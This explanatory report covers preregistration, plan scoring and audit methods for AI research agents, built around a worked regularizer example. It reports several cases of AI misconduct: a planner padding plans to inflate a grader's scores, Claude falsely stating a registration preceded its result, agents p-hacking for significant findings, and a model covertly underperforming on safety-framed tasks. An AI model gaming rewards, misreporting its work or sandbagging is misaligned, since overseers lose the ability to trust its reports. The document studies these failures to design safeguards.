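The organizers considered the pilot a success and received several requests to repeat it, according to NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop*. The 2021 edition accepted ten proposals. Its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, describes five-page plans, a workshop in December, and a deadline for results the following spring. The second review was meant only to confirm that authors had made a "good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments. This standard is looser than the one journals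 apply at Stage 2, and much looser than the condition for a = 1.

The trials do not seem to have changed how the field works. Søgaard and colleagues saw no sign of a change in practice by early 2023, and a year later Karl and colleagues wrote that preregistration had not caught on in machine learning. They attributed this partly to the speed of the field and to researchers' need to change their plans as they work.

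## Writing the plan and scoring it before the results

Under the two-stage rule, graders score the agent's plan before any results exist, and part of the agent's reward depends on that score. Graders can judge only what the agent has written down, and if the plan leaves a choice open, the agent can make it after seeing the results. The plan therefore has to be much more specific than an ordinary description of a method.

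### What the plan has to contain

Suppose a developer asks an agent whether a new regularizer improves the accuracy of an image classifier. A regularizer is a change to training that discourages the classifier from memorizing its training images. The agent trains the classifier several times with the new regularizer and several times with the usual one, called weight decay. Each run depends partly on chance, such as the classifier's starting weights, and a number called the seed fixes those chance elements. In pilot runs with different seeds, accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The agent could then file this plan:

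| Part of the plan | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new regularizer raises accuracy |
| Rival explanation | Any gain comes from extra tuning |
| Primary metric | Accuracy on a named test set, measured once, at the end of each run |
| Baseline | The same classifier with weight decay |
| Tuning budget | 20 trial runs for each version, compared on the validation set |
| Smallest effect that matters | 0.5 percentage points |
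| Seeds | 14 new seeds for each version |
| Outcome-neutral checks | The baseline comes within 0.5 points of its published accuracy; removing weight decay lowers accuracy, as in earlier research; the logs show that the new regularizer was switched on |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 28 runs; repeat a run only if the hardware fails |

The equal tuning budgets guard against gains that come from extra tuning rather than from the new regularizer. Every regularizer has settings, such as its strength, and an agent that tries 20 settings of the new one but leaves weight decay on its defaults may find such a gain. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) includes weak baselines among the reasons to doubt a research agent's claims.

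The number of seeds the plan needs depends on the smallest effect that matters. With 14 seeds per version, a one-sided test at a threshold of 0.05 has just over an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.5 points. With three seeds, the chance is a little under 30%.

The plan ends with a table that assigns a conclusion to every possible result. It uses the 90% confidence interval for the gain, which is roughly the range of gains that fit the data.

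| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Interval entirely above 0.5 points | The regularizer helps by enough to matter |
| Interval entirely above 0, but not entirely above 0.5 | It helps, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| Interval includes 0 and stays below 0.5 | It does not help by enough to matter |
| Interval includes both 0 and 0.5 | The experiment is inconclusive |
| Interval entirely below 0 | It lowers accuracy |
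| An outcome-neutral check fails | No conclusion about the regularizer |

With 14 seeds per version, the interval should extend about 0.32 points on either side of the measured gain. A measured gain of zero would then rule out a true gain of 0.5 points, and the developer could stop using the regularizer on this classifier. With three seeds, the interval would extend about 0.87 points on either side, so the same measurement would be inconclusive. Once an agent has filed this table, it can no longer present an inconclusive result as evidence that the regularizer is useless, or present a tiny gain as a success.

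Several of these items also appear in the template that Vaccaro (2026) proposes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. The template is for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, so developers have to adapt it for experiments that agents run. Vaccaro illustrates the need for preregistration with a test of anchoring, the tendency of a numerical estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Nine language models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other variations gave 2,430 reasonable versions of the same experiment. The results ranged from below zero to above 1 on an index where people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could have claimed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse by choosing which versions to report.

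Four of the template's requirements carry over almost directly:

- Exact materials. Vaccaro asks for the full text of every prompt and the precise version of every model. The regularizer plan needs the code, the version of the dataset and the settings of the training software.
- Pilot history. A researcher who tried 15 prompts before registering one has not necessarily done anything wrong, but she may have picked the one that gave the expected pattern. The agent should likewise state how many versions of the regularizer it tried, and use fresh seeds for the real test.
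- Complete robustness checks. If the agent wants to repeat the comparison on three datasets, it names them in advance and reports all three.
- Conditional choices. The agent may adapt the study to early data if it has written the rule beforehand, such as switching to a harder dataset if the baseline's accuracy exceeds 99%.

Vaccaro's catalogue of risky choices has only a loose equivalent to the tuning budget, a warning against giving some conditions more computing time or longer answers than others. Unequal tuning can easily produce a false gain in machine learning, so the tuning budget needs its own line in the plan.

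Vaccaro also answers economists who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that when an experiment is so cheap and quick, a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report one. The risk is even greater with an agent that can start the next version without waiting for a person.

### Scoring a plan with a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) extracted rubrics from published papers because experts could not write one for each of the thousands of questions used to train an agent. A language model read each paper and wrote a research goal, criteria that a good plan should meet, and a reference plan. A second model kept the ten best criteria.

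In one of their examples, the goal is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some criteria repeat demands in the goal, such as full automation. Others cover things the goal does not mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documentation.

The model in training, which they call the planner, saw only the goal. The grader was a frozen copy of the same model that could also see the criteria and the reference plan, which made grading easier than planning. For each criterion, it looked at the relevant part of the plan for seven general faults, including vagueness, overlooked flaws and wasted effort. A criterion counted as met only if the grader found none of them. The reward was

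reward = share of criteria met − penalty

where the penalty was 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or broke the required format, and 0 otherwise. Goel and colleagues trained the planner on 6,872 goals from machine-learning papers, without running any of the experiments it proposed.

They then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training for 100 new goals, with three experts per goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and its average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They also rated 84% of the extracted criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. But the improvement was uneven:

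| Question put to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with less needless complexity? | 36.4% |

The training therefore produced more thorough plans that were harder to carry out. The experts' forecast of better outcomes is untested, since nobody ran the studies.

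Both the specific criteria and the general faults seem to be necessary. When the team trained a smaller model with both, its plans met 29.7% of the criteria, according to a stronger grader. When the team left out either one, the figure was about 20%. Training the model to imitate the reference plans reduced the share of criteria met from 12% to 3.4%, because the model picked up the plans' style and began to ignore explicit requirements.

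A rubric is less useful if the question gives away the criteria. If a developer asks for a regularizer test that uses at most 100 hours of computing time, and one criterion is that the plan stays within that limit, an agent may earn credit just by repeating it. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that a model could infer 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in earlier datasets from the question alone. They reduced this to 3.7% by writing the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. Some leakage may be deliberate, because a plan should respect the limits in the question. The grader then has to check whether the proposed runs would fit into 100 hours, not just whether the plan mentions the limit.

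PaperGym also has separate tests for two skills that a single score can obscure. In the first test, a model has to propose a new method. In the second, it is given the method and has to provide only the experiments, which is closer to the regularizer task. Of six leading general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the second test, with 39.6 out of 100.

In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the task, related work and method from each of 300 machine-learning papers and asked for a full experimental plan. A language model graded six parts of each plan from 0 to 5 by comparing them with the original study. The average total was 14.8 out of 30, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, scored 18.6. Every model did worse on datasets, baselines and metrics than on the overall structure of the experiments, and none reached an average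 of 3 out of 5 on any of those three parts.

Web search made no significant difference for five of the seven models, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 18.2 to 16.8. Newer models may well do better, and the grader may have marked down suitable datasets because the original researchers had used different ones. Still, a plan can look well organized but have the wrong baseline or metric, and then its result means little either way. Liu and colleagues gave zero to any part of a plan with a fatal flaw, such as an invented dataset or a metric that did not fit the task. A developer could do the same, so that good writing elsewhere in the plan can't make up for a baseline that does not exist.

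Rubrics extracted from papers have another weakness as a reward for null results. The papers mostly report successes, so a criterion about the method may describe the idea that happened to work, and an agent that proposes a reasonable alternative would then lose credit. Criteria about the experiments are safer, because a fair baseline and enough seeds are good practice whether or not the method works.

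### Scoring a plan by expected information gain

A rubric can check that a plan states the number of seeds, but it does not measure how much the experiment would teach. Expected information gain does. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956, and it is the average reduction in uncertainty that an experiment is predicted to bring. For a hypothesis with probability p of being true, uncertainty in bits is

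H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty about a yes-or-no question, measured as entropy, is highest at 1 bit, when the probability of yes is 50%, and is 0 when the answer is certain. An experiment's expected information gain is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

Suppose the graders think it equally likely that the regularizer improves accuracy by 0.5 points and that it does nothing. With a false-positive rate of 0.05 and 80% power, the chance of a positive result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 42.5%. After a null result, the probability that the regularizer works is

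(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 17%

The table compares this design with one that has 30% power.

| Power | Result | Chance of this result | Belief that the regularizer works | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Positive | 42.5% | 94% | 0.32 bits |
| 0.8 | Null | 57.5% | 17% | 0.67 bits |
| 0.3 | Positive | 17.5% | 86% | 0.59 bits |
| 0.3 | Null | 82.5% | 42% | 0.98 bits |

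The stronger design has an expected information gain of 1 − (0.425 × 0.32 + 0.575 × 0.67), or about 0.48 bits, compared with about 0.09 bits for the weaker one. The weaker design will probably produce a null result, which would lower the graders' belief only from 50% to 42%. Rewarding expected information gain therefore strongly favours the stronger design, even though the weaker one would do better under a reward for null results as such.

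The same arithmetic shows the value of outcome-neutral checks. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a bug leaves the regularizer switched off. If nobody checks, the real power of the stronger design falls from 0.8 to 0.65 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05). The probability that the regularizer works, given a null result, is then 27% instead of 17%, and the expected gain drops from 0.48 to 0.32 bits.

A question with a nearly certain answer scores low. If graders are 99% sure that a method works, testing it with 80% power scores only 0.02 bits. A hypothesis they consider 10% likely scores 0.21 bits, so this score also penalizes the long shots that Gross and Bergstrom worried about.

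Someone other than the agent should supply the numbers, however. Suppose the agent assumes that the regularizer will add 1.5 points instead of 0.5. Three seeds per version would then appear to give about 90% power and an expected gain of 0.64 bits. If the true improvement is 0.5 points, the same design has an expected gain of less than 0.1 bits. A developer can prevent this by setting the smallest effect herself, estimating the noise from earlier runs and asking separate graders for the starting probability.

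Researchers have begun to train language models directly on expected information gain, mostly using the game Twenty Questions. Each question in the game is a small experiment, and a good one divides the remaining possibilities evenly. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) more than doubled a small model's success rate this way in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. A model twice the size improved by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. On simulated medical interviews, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger one's barely changed. The reward also included points for guessing correctly, so the improvement in the game is not due to rewarding information gain alone.

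In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) left out the reward for winning. They used a fixed list of 200 animals as the possible answers, and a larger model estimated the probability of a yes, a no or a maybe for each animal. Because these estimates did not come from the model being trained, it could not raise its reward by changing its own estimates.

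They also compared rewarding a question for the information it was expected to bring, averaged over all possible answers, with rewarding it for the information it actually brought in that game. The expected reward worked better for animals, plants and countries, but not for celebrities. A good question can still get an unhelpful answer, and averaging over the possible answers removes that luck from the score. Scoring a research plan before its results exist has the same advantage.

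The approach depends on having the right list of possibilities. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list containing only mammals, the question "Is it a mammal?" scored almost nothing, since the answer was always yes. The model did badly on other animals and was worse even on mammals than a model trained on a mixed list. Research questions rarely come with a complete list. If an accuracy gain comes from a fault in the data, and the agent's list of explanations leaves that out, the experiment that would expose the fault may score close to zero.

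An experiment may also be valuable only because it prepares for a later one. The agent needs to know how much accuracy varies between seeds to choose the number of runs, even though measuring this reveals nothing about the regularizer. In one controlled test, Kriz and colleagues found that a model learned to take such a preparatory step when the reward covered two steps, and did much better than a model rewarded for one. Their training still covered only a few steps.

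In *Designing Informative Actions*, Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to a task closer to machine-learning research. In each of 30 simulated cases, a model with six added components had improved on some datasets, and an agent had to propose an experiment to find out why. The agent could remove any combination of components and choose the number of seeds, within a budget. Its score was the information gained per unit of budget used, as a percentage of what the best design within the budget would achieve.

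When a proposal left out details, the team scored it as the average of several experiments that would fit the description. Proposals that only named a type of experiment scored 13.4%, while complete designs scored 75.6% with one family of models and 57.2% with the other. The gap partly reflects the team's own choices, because it filled in the missing details from the same generic list for every model. Developers can still use this rule to penalize agents for vague plans, even when no grader objects to the vagueness.

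Eighteen people with graduate research experience also ranked proposals for a separate set of 60 scenarios. Their rankings agreed fairly well with the measure (an average correlation of 0.73 within each scenario). All the experimental outcomes were simulated, so the study does not show that high-scoring designs would have settled a real question.

For the regularizer, a developer could combine the two methods. Graders would use the rubric to reject plans with a fatal flaw and to judge whether the question is worth asking. The developer would then use the information calculation to compare the remaining designs.

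### Whether the graders are good enough

Either method needs a grader with sound judgement, and for most agents that grader will be another language model. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, including some that do very well on other tasks. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

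The human figure of 77% applies to unusually clear cases. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Before they discussed the proposals, their preferences matched only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Baig and colleagues raised the agreement by having researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They then kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and that rested on a gap of at least two points out of five. If a developer hired one expert to choose between two ordinary plans, a second expert might choose the other plan.

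The models also made errors unrelated to the quality of the research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points.

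Those 18 pairs matter especially for training, because reinforcement learning often compares several attempts at the same task. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall 60%, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. Some of this may be harmless, since a developer who asks about a regularizer wants a plan that answers her question. But the test gives her little reason to trust a model's ranking of several such plans.

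Averaging many verdicts helps only if the errors are independent. If 13 graders are each right 60% of the time, independently, their majority vote is right 77% of the time. If all 13 overvalue the same kind of proposal, more votes don't help. Showing each pair in both orders is an easy way to remove one shared error, the bias from presentation order.

TASTE may understate how well a model would grade the regularizer plan. The correct answers in TASTE were opinions on which experts do not always agree, whereas an experiment can settle whether a regularizer improves accuracy. But the grader still has to judge the plan without seeing results, as the models in TASTE did. Before relying on a model, a developer could compare its verdicts on similar plans with experts' verdicts. She should have people grade plans for safety research.

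Weak graders can still provide a useful training signal. Goel and colleagues asked three leading models to compare the same plans as their experts, and agreement was low (0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet training with an even weaker grader produced plans that the experts preferred. Errors on single plans matter little if they cancel out over thousands of plans, but errors that an agent can find and exploit are dangerous.

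### How a plan score can fail

One such error developed in the experiments by Goel and colleagues. They limited plans to 750 words because earlier versions had grown much longer during training. A longer plan is likely to touch on more criteria, and language models tend to favour long answers. Even with the limit, the planner learned to pad its later plans with superfluous details, which may have misled the grader used in training. After about 120 training steps, that grader's scores kept rising, but scores from a stronger grader not used in training stopped rising with them. The training grader also judged the plans increasingly efficient, while the stronger one judged them increasingly wasteful.

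Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100, before the two graders' scores diverged. A developer can watch for the same divergence, as long as she never trains on the second grader. She can also delete a paragraph that doesn't affect the proposed experiment and grade the plan again. If the score falls, the grader has been rewarding the wording rather than the experiment.

Fluent plans that cannot work are harder to detect by reading. They may cite a dataset that does not exist, or a baseline whose code nobody has released. In tests by Liu and colleagues, up to 14% of a model's plans contained such a fatal flaw, and the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 nearly doubled when it could search the web. They reduced the rate to under 3% with a workflow that made the model choose and verify its datasets and baselines before it planned the experiments.

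A developer can also have a separate coding agent set up the study from the plan alone, downloading the data and running each version for a few seconds. The grader should learn only whether the setup worked, not how accurate the classifier was. If the coding agent has to guess the batch size or cannot find the baseline, the plan is not ready. If the agent later abandons or amends a high share of accepted plans, that would also suggest the plans were not ready.

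Trivial questions are the most awkward failure because the experiments can be flawless. An agent might ask whether a classifier becomes less accurate when half of its training labels are wrong. The plan could satisfy every criterion about baselines and seeds even though nobody doubts the answer. Its expected information gain will be low, provided the graders set the starting probability honestly. The developer can check for trivial questions by asking the graders to predict each result before the study runs. If they are right 95% of the time, the agent is mostly confirming what they already knew.

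Expected information gain measures how much an experiment reveals about a question but has no term for whether the question matters, so it fails on a different kind of trivial question. Suppose an agent asks whether seed 17 gives a more accurate classifier than seed 18. Nobody can predict the answer, and if each seed always produces the same classifier, one run of each settles it. The experiment therefore scores a full bit, more than twice as much as the 28-run test of the regularizer.

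The developer can partly fix this by requiring the agent to add to the table of conclusions what she should do after each result, such as adopt the regularizer, drop it or run more seeds. For the comparison of two seeds, every row would list the same action, and a grader could reject the plan for that reason. Rejecting such plans would also exclude some basic research that has no immediate use, so the developer would need to exempt questions that a person has already judged worth asking.

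## Locking the plan, checking it was followed and grading the report

A high plan score means little if the agent can later rewrite the plan or depart from it without saying so. Under the two-stage rule, the factor a is 1 only if the agent followed its plan and the outcome-neutral checks passed, so the developer needs a reliable way to verify both. The record of human researchers suggests that she should not rely on the agent's own account.

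### How closely researchers follow their plans

In *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, Clayson, Carbine and colleagues examined research that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports, 92 of which had led to published papers. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, the researchers compared each paper with its plan on eight points, including the hypothesis, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the statistical methods. Only 15 papers (16%) matched their plans fully, and the average match was 60%.

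Clayson does not suspect fraud. Busy researchers probably don't bother to report small changes they think won't affect the result. But the effect of many of these changes is unknown.

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies that earned a preregistration badge from one leading psychology journal between February 2015 and November 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 300 papers with their plans and found inconsistencies in how researchers measured and manipulated their variables, how they collected data, which statistical model they used and what they counted as support for a hypothesis.

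*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (2024), the fuller account of those 300 studies, adds that the plans often lacked methodological detail, which makes the adherence figures hard to interpret. If a plan states only "we will exclude outliers", researchers can exclude almost any data and still appear to have followed it. Many sports scientists had likewise registered no hypothesis, or a different one from the one they published.

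Few people check whether a study followed its registered plan. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. It also suggests that some authors are unaware of their own departures from the plan, because finding them takes so much work.

If the developer set a to 0 for every mismatch, and agents behaved like the EEG researchers, 84% of finished studies would earn no reward. She therefore needs a way to find departures from the plan and a rule for handling them.

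### Which departures are legitimate

Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, argues that not every departure is a problem. He judges each one by how it affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. Dropping the three worst runs of a new method makes a test less severe, but repeating three runs that crashed does not.

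Lakens describes five occasions for departing from a plan. The table applies them to the comparison of the new regularizer with weight decay.

| Occasion | Invented example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | A server fails during three runs | Repeat them with the same seeds |
| Error in the plan | The plan names the wrong version of the dataset | Correct it before opening the test set |
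| Missing information | The plan has no rule for a run in which training breaks down | Choose a rule without knowing which method the run used |
| Failed statistical assumption | Accuracy varies far more with the new regularizer than with weight decay | Add a test that allows for this, and report both tests |
| False background assumption | The baseline already scores 99.9%, so no method can add 0.5 points | Submit a new plan with a harder dataset |

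The timing of a change matters as much as the reason for it. If the agent changes a rule before it can see any test results, it cannot be choosing the rule because it gives a better answer. Once the agent can see results, even a sensible change makes the false-positive rate uncertain, as in any exploratory analysis. The agent should then report the planned analysis next to the new one, and base its main conclusion on the planned one unless that analysis is clearly invalid.

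The size of a departure from the plan matters too. The documentation for Metacheck, a tool from Scienceverse, lists a changed sample size among the most common departures but notes that the difference may be a single observation.

*When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a standard template that Willroth and Atherton have proposed for declaring departures from a plan. A developer could require the agent to state what the plan was, what the agent did instead and why, whether it had already seen any test results, and what the conclusion would be under the original rule. The developer can check most of these answers against a log.

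### Locking the plan

For the regularizer study, the procedure could work like this:

1. The agent submits its plan to a server that it cannot edit. The server stores the text, the time and a hash, which is a short string calculated from the text. Changing even one comma would almost certainly produce a different hash.
2. The server also holds the test set. Before the lock, the agent can use only training and validation data.
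3. The system that launches the agent's jobs logs every run, including exploratory runs and crashes, with its code, settings, seed and outcome.
4. The agent can amend the plan only by adding a dated entry that states what it knew at the time. The original text stays in place.
5. When all 28 runs have finished, the server scores the classifiers once and releases the results together, so the agent cannot stop early at a favourable moment.
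6. Software compares the plan, the log and the finished report.

A hash proves that the text has not changed since the server stored it, but not that the agent wrote the plan before seeing the results, so the server must also control access to the test set.

A case from November 2026 illustrates why the agent should not keep these records itself. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes studies of how well AI models find faults in other models' work. Anthropic's Claude designed and ran the experiments, analysed the results and wrote them up under Dong's direction. Claude was supposed to register each study in advance, but it registered one analysis a day after it had computed the result and saved it to the project's repository. Claude wrote in the registration document that the registration had come first. Dong withdrew the document and disclosed what had happened.

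The agent may have lost track of the order of events, but the false statement would still mislead a reader. Because the agent had already saved its result in the repository, the dates there contradicted the document. However, an agent with full control of a repository can usually rewrite its history.

The agent's other records had gaps too. It saved one amendment together with the materials the amendment was supposed to govern, and another after two pilot measurements had already used the new rule. One rater's original replies and log existed only in a temporary folder and were destroyed after a reviewer raised a problem with them, so nobody can now check that rater's labels.

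Telling an agent not to open the test results would also be a poor substitute for blocking its access to them. Dong once tried to have a reviewing model recompute a result without knowing the claimed answer. The prompt left out every figure but listed two files that contained them.

### Keeping failed attempts on record

A log of runs can show that the agent trained 60 classifiers without showing what it was trying to find out. Some newer research systems also record the reasoning. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026) describes a record where an agent can add hypotheses, experiments, results and reviews but cannot overwrite earlier entries. A correction becomes a new entry linked to the old one. Failed, cancelled and negative attempts stay in the history if the agent recorded them.

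Luo acknowledges that the system cannot recover events that nobody recorded, and that anyone with direct access to the storage can bypass its rules. A developer should therefore have the job launcher create the entries for runs and let the agent add only the explanations.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes an agent that assigns each hypothesis a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation step. The agent can call a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In one materials-science run, it proposed a hypothesis at 0.35 and called it refuted after new evidence lowered the probability to 0.16. The refuted hypothesis remains on record with its evidence, so the agent cannot test two ideas, drop the one that fails and present the other as its only prediction.

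However, the probabilities are the agent's own judgements. Every hypothesis it proposed with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi say it may have judged these hypotheses well or may not have tested them hard enough. The record is useful for counting abandoned ideas, but not for establishing whether the agent abandoned the right ones.

### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

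Ordinary code can do much of the comparison if the plan has separate fields for the seeds, metric, tuning budget and stopping rule. It can count the runs, check that both methods received 20 tuning trials and confirm that each number in the report comes from the right run.

Dong tested which faults such checks catch. The agent turned 74 correct solutions to scientific programming problems into small packages, each with a program, a log, a results file and a report. It then made a faulty copy of each. In 49 of the copies, the documents disagreed with one another, and in the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in every document. The automatic checks caught all 49 inconsistent copies but none of the other 25.

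A language model from a different company caught 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the program. It also flagged 12 of the 74 clean packages. Eight of those flags identified real mistakes in how the agent had built the packages, and four were wrong. The method is limited to short calculations like these, because no model can work out how accurate a classifier will be after hours of training without running the program. For the regularizer study, a log that the agent cannot edit is better protection, because the agent cannot change the record to match a false number.

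Consistency can also hide an honest mistake. In another of Dong's studies, an auditing model read the wrong program 384 times. Every automatic check passed because the checks only confirmed that all conditions used the same program. The agent eventually noticed that a program on its screen gave the right answer when it was supposed to give a wrong one.

Comparing two pieces of prose is harder, and RegCheck uses a language model for only part of the job. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software finds the most relevant passages in the plan and the paper by matching keywords and meaning. A language model then uses those passages to classify each item as a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. By default, it assesses each item separately so that a mistake about the hypothesis does not affect its verdict on the statistics. The user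 can click through to the exact quotations.

Cummins and colleagues illustrate RegCheck with an invented diabetes trial. The trial's plan excludes patients whose kidney function is below 30 on a standard measure, but the trial's paper gives the limit as 45. The plan's main outcome is the average change in blood sugar, while the paper reports the share of patients who reached a target. RegCheck flags both discrepancies. It also flags a sample of 212 patients instead of 300, even though the paper explains that recruitment was slow. It cannot find the planned result on body weight, so it returns "insufficient evidence" and leaves the user to check any supplementary files.

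Cummins and colleagues had no accuracy figure for RegCheck as of July 2026. Their impression from extensive use is that it is generally very accurate, but they are still testing it against human coders and advise users to verify everything in the meantime. Because people often disagree about what counts as a departure from the plan, the standard is that RegCheck should agree with people as closely as people agree with one another. In the uniAKTUELL interview *Transparency in clinical trials*, Cummins says that a human must make the important decisions because AI cannot take responsibility for its errors.

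The closest measured example is a different system, tested by Ying, Vorland and colleagues in *Using GPT to Identify Changes in Clinical Trial Outcomes Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Three older OpenAI models voted on whether researchers had changed the outcomes registered for 150 trials. The models matched outcomes between two versions of a registry entry with 99.8% accuracy. Their accuracy in detecting changes ranged from 87.2% to 94.8%, depending on which of five parts of the outcome, such as its time point, they compared.

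Those rates are good enough to show a person where to look but too low for automatic penalties. If errors on the five parts were independent, the models would judge all five correctly for only about 60% of outcomes. The task was also easier than RegCheck's, because both documents were structured registry entries. The models took about two minutes per trial, and people then needed 27 minutes to check the answers.

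A developer can reduce disputes by showing the agent a list of apparent departures from the plan before it submits its final report, and requiring it to correct or explain each one. Economists were more willing to supply missing results when they received a form that already listed them, and Cummins and colleagues recommend that authors run RegCheck on their own manuscripts. But the agent could also learn which departures the software misses, so the developer should reserve some checks for the final grading.

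### Replaying the agent's choice of analysis

Sometimes the agent has seen the data before it chooses an analysis. A social scientist might give it an old survey and ask for an interesting result. A log can record that the agent looked at ten analyses, but not how much the results influenced its choice.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) estimates that influence by running the agent again. It first demonstrates the problem with simulated data in which every true effect is zero. Four leading agents, when asked for a compelling finding, reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from an honest single test.

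Their method, selective replay, begins after the agent has chosen an analysis and reported a p-value, p. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the agent's saved code on each. They put the subsamples where the p-value is at least as low as p in a "favourable" group and the rest in another. Then they give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and record how often each copy chooses the same analysis. If f is that share in the favourable group and g is the share in the other group, then

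corrected p-value = pf / (pf + (1 − p)g)

Suppose the agent reports p = 0.03. Its copies choose the same analysis on 60% of favourable subsamples and 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. If both shares were 40%, the result would not have influenced the choice, and the corrected p-value would still be 0.03.

The selection multiplier is the ratio of the corrected p-value to the original, about 2.8 in this example. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. So an agent's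 statement that it did not go looking for a result is weak evidence.

In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. It has several conditions, however:

- The agent must describe its analysis accurately and write code that does what it says. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent". The method corrects for selection but not for false reporting.
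- The agent must choose the same analysis reasonably often. With a prompt such as "find me something interesting", it may rarely choose the same one twice.
- Results must not influence the prompt. If a person reads the first answer and asks for another, the replay cannot reproduce that person's choice.
- The dataset has to be large, because the subsamples must be much smaller than the whole but still big enough to analyse.

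The last condition rules out the regularizer study, which produces only 28 results. Replay is also slow, since choosing an analysis sometimes took an agent 157,000 times as long as running the code. A developer who locks the plan before the agent sees any relevant data does not need the correction. She could use replay for results from existing datasets and to occasionally audit agents that claim to have ignored the results.

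### Testing the whole procedure

Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues built *ReplicatorBench* (2026) to test whether AI agents can repeat published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The benchmark combines a locked plan with a graded outcome. Each agent must preregister its replication before carrying it out, according to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026).

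The benchmark then grades how well the agent finds the right information about the original study, designs and runs the new analysis, and interprets the result in light of the original claim. It scores the agent's reasoning, adherence to the plan, and handling of ambiguous or missing information, as well as the accuracy of its outputs.

Some of the studies replicate and others do not, so an agent that confirms every claim or rejects every claim will do badly. This makes ReplicatorBench a useful but partial rehearsal for the two-stage rule. The agent is testing someone else's claim, so the benchmark does not show whether it would choose a worthwhile question. An agent may also have read about some of the replications during training, and could then get the right answer without doing the work properly.

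### The cheap null

Rewarding null results as much as positive ones can mean rewarding bad work as much as good work. The easiest way to find no effect is to run an experiment that is unlikely to detect one. An agent could run the regularizer test with three seeds per method instead of 14, or overlook a bug that switches the regularizer off. The agent could describe either experiment accurately and still mislead a reader about the regularizer.

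An agent may also do weaker work on purpose or for reasons that nobody understands. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on some coding tasks when they were framed as safety research, and that the model did not disclose this.

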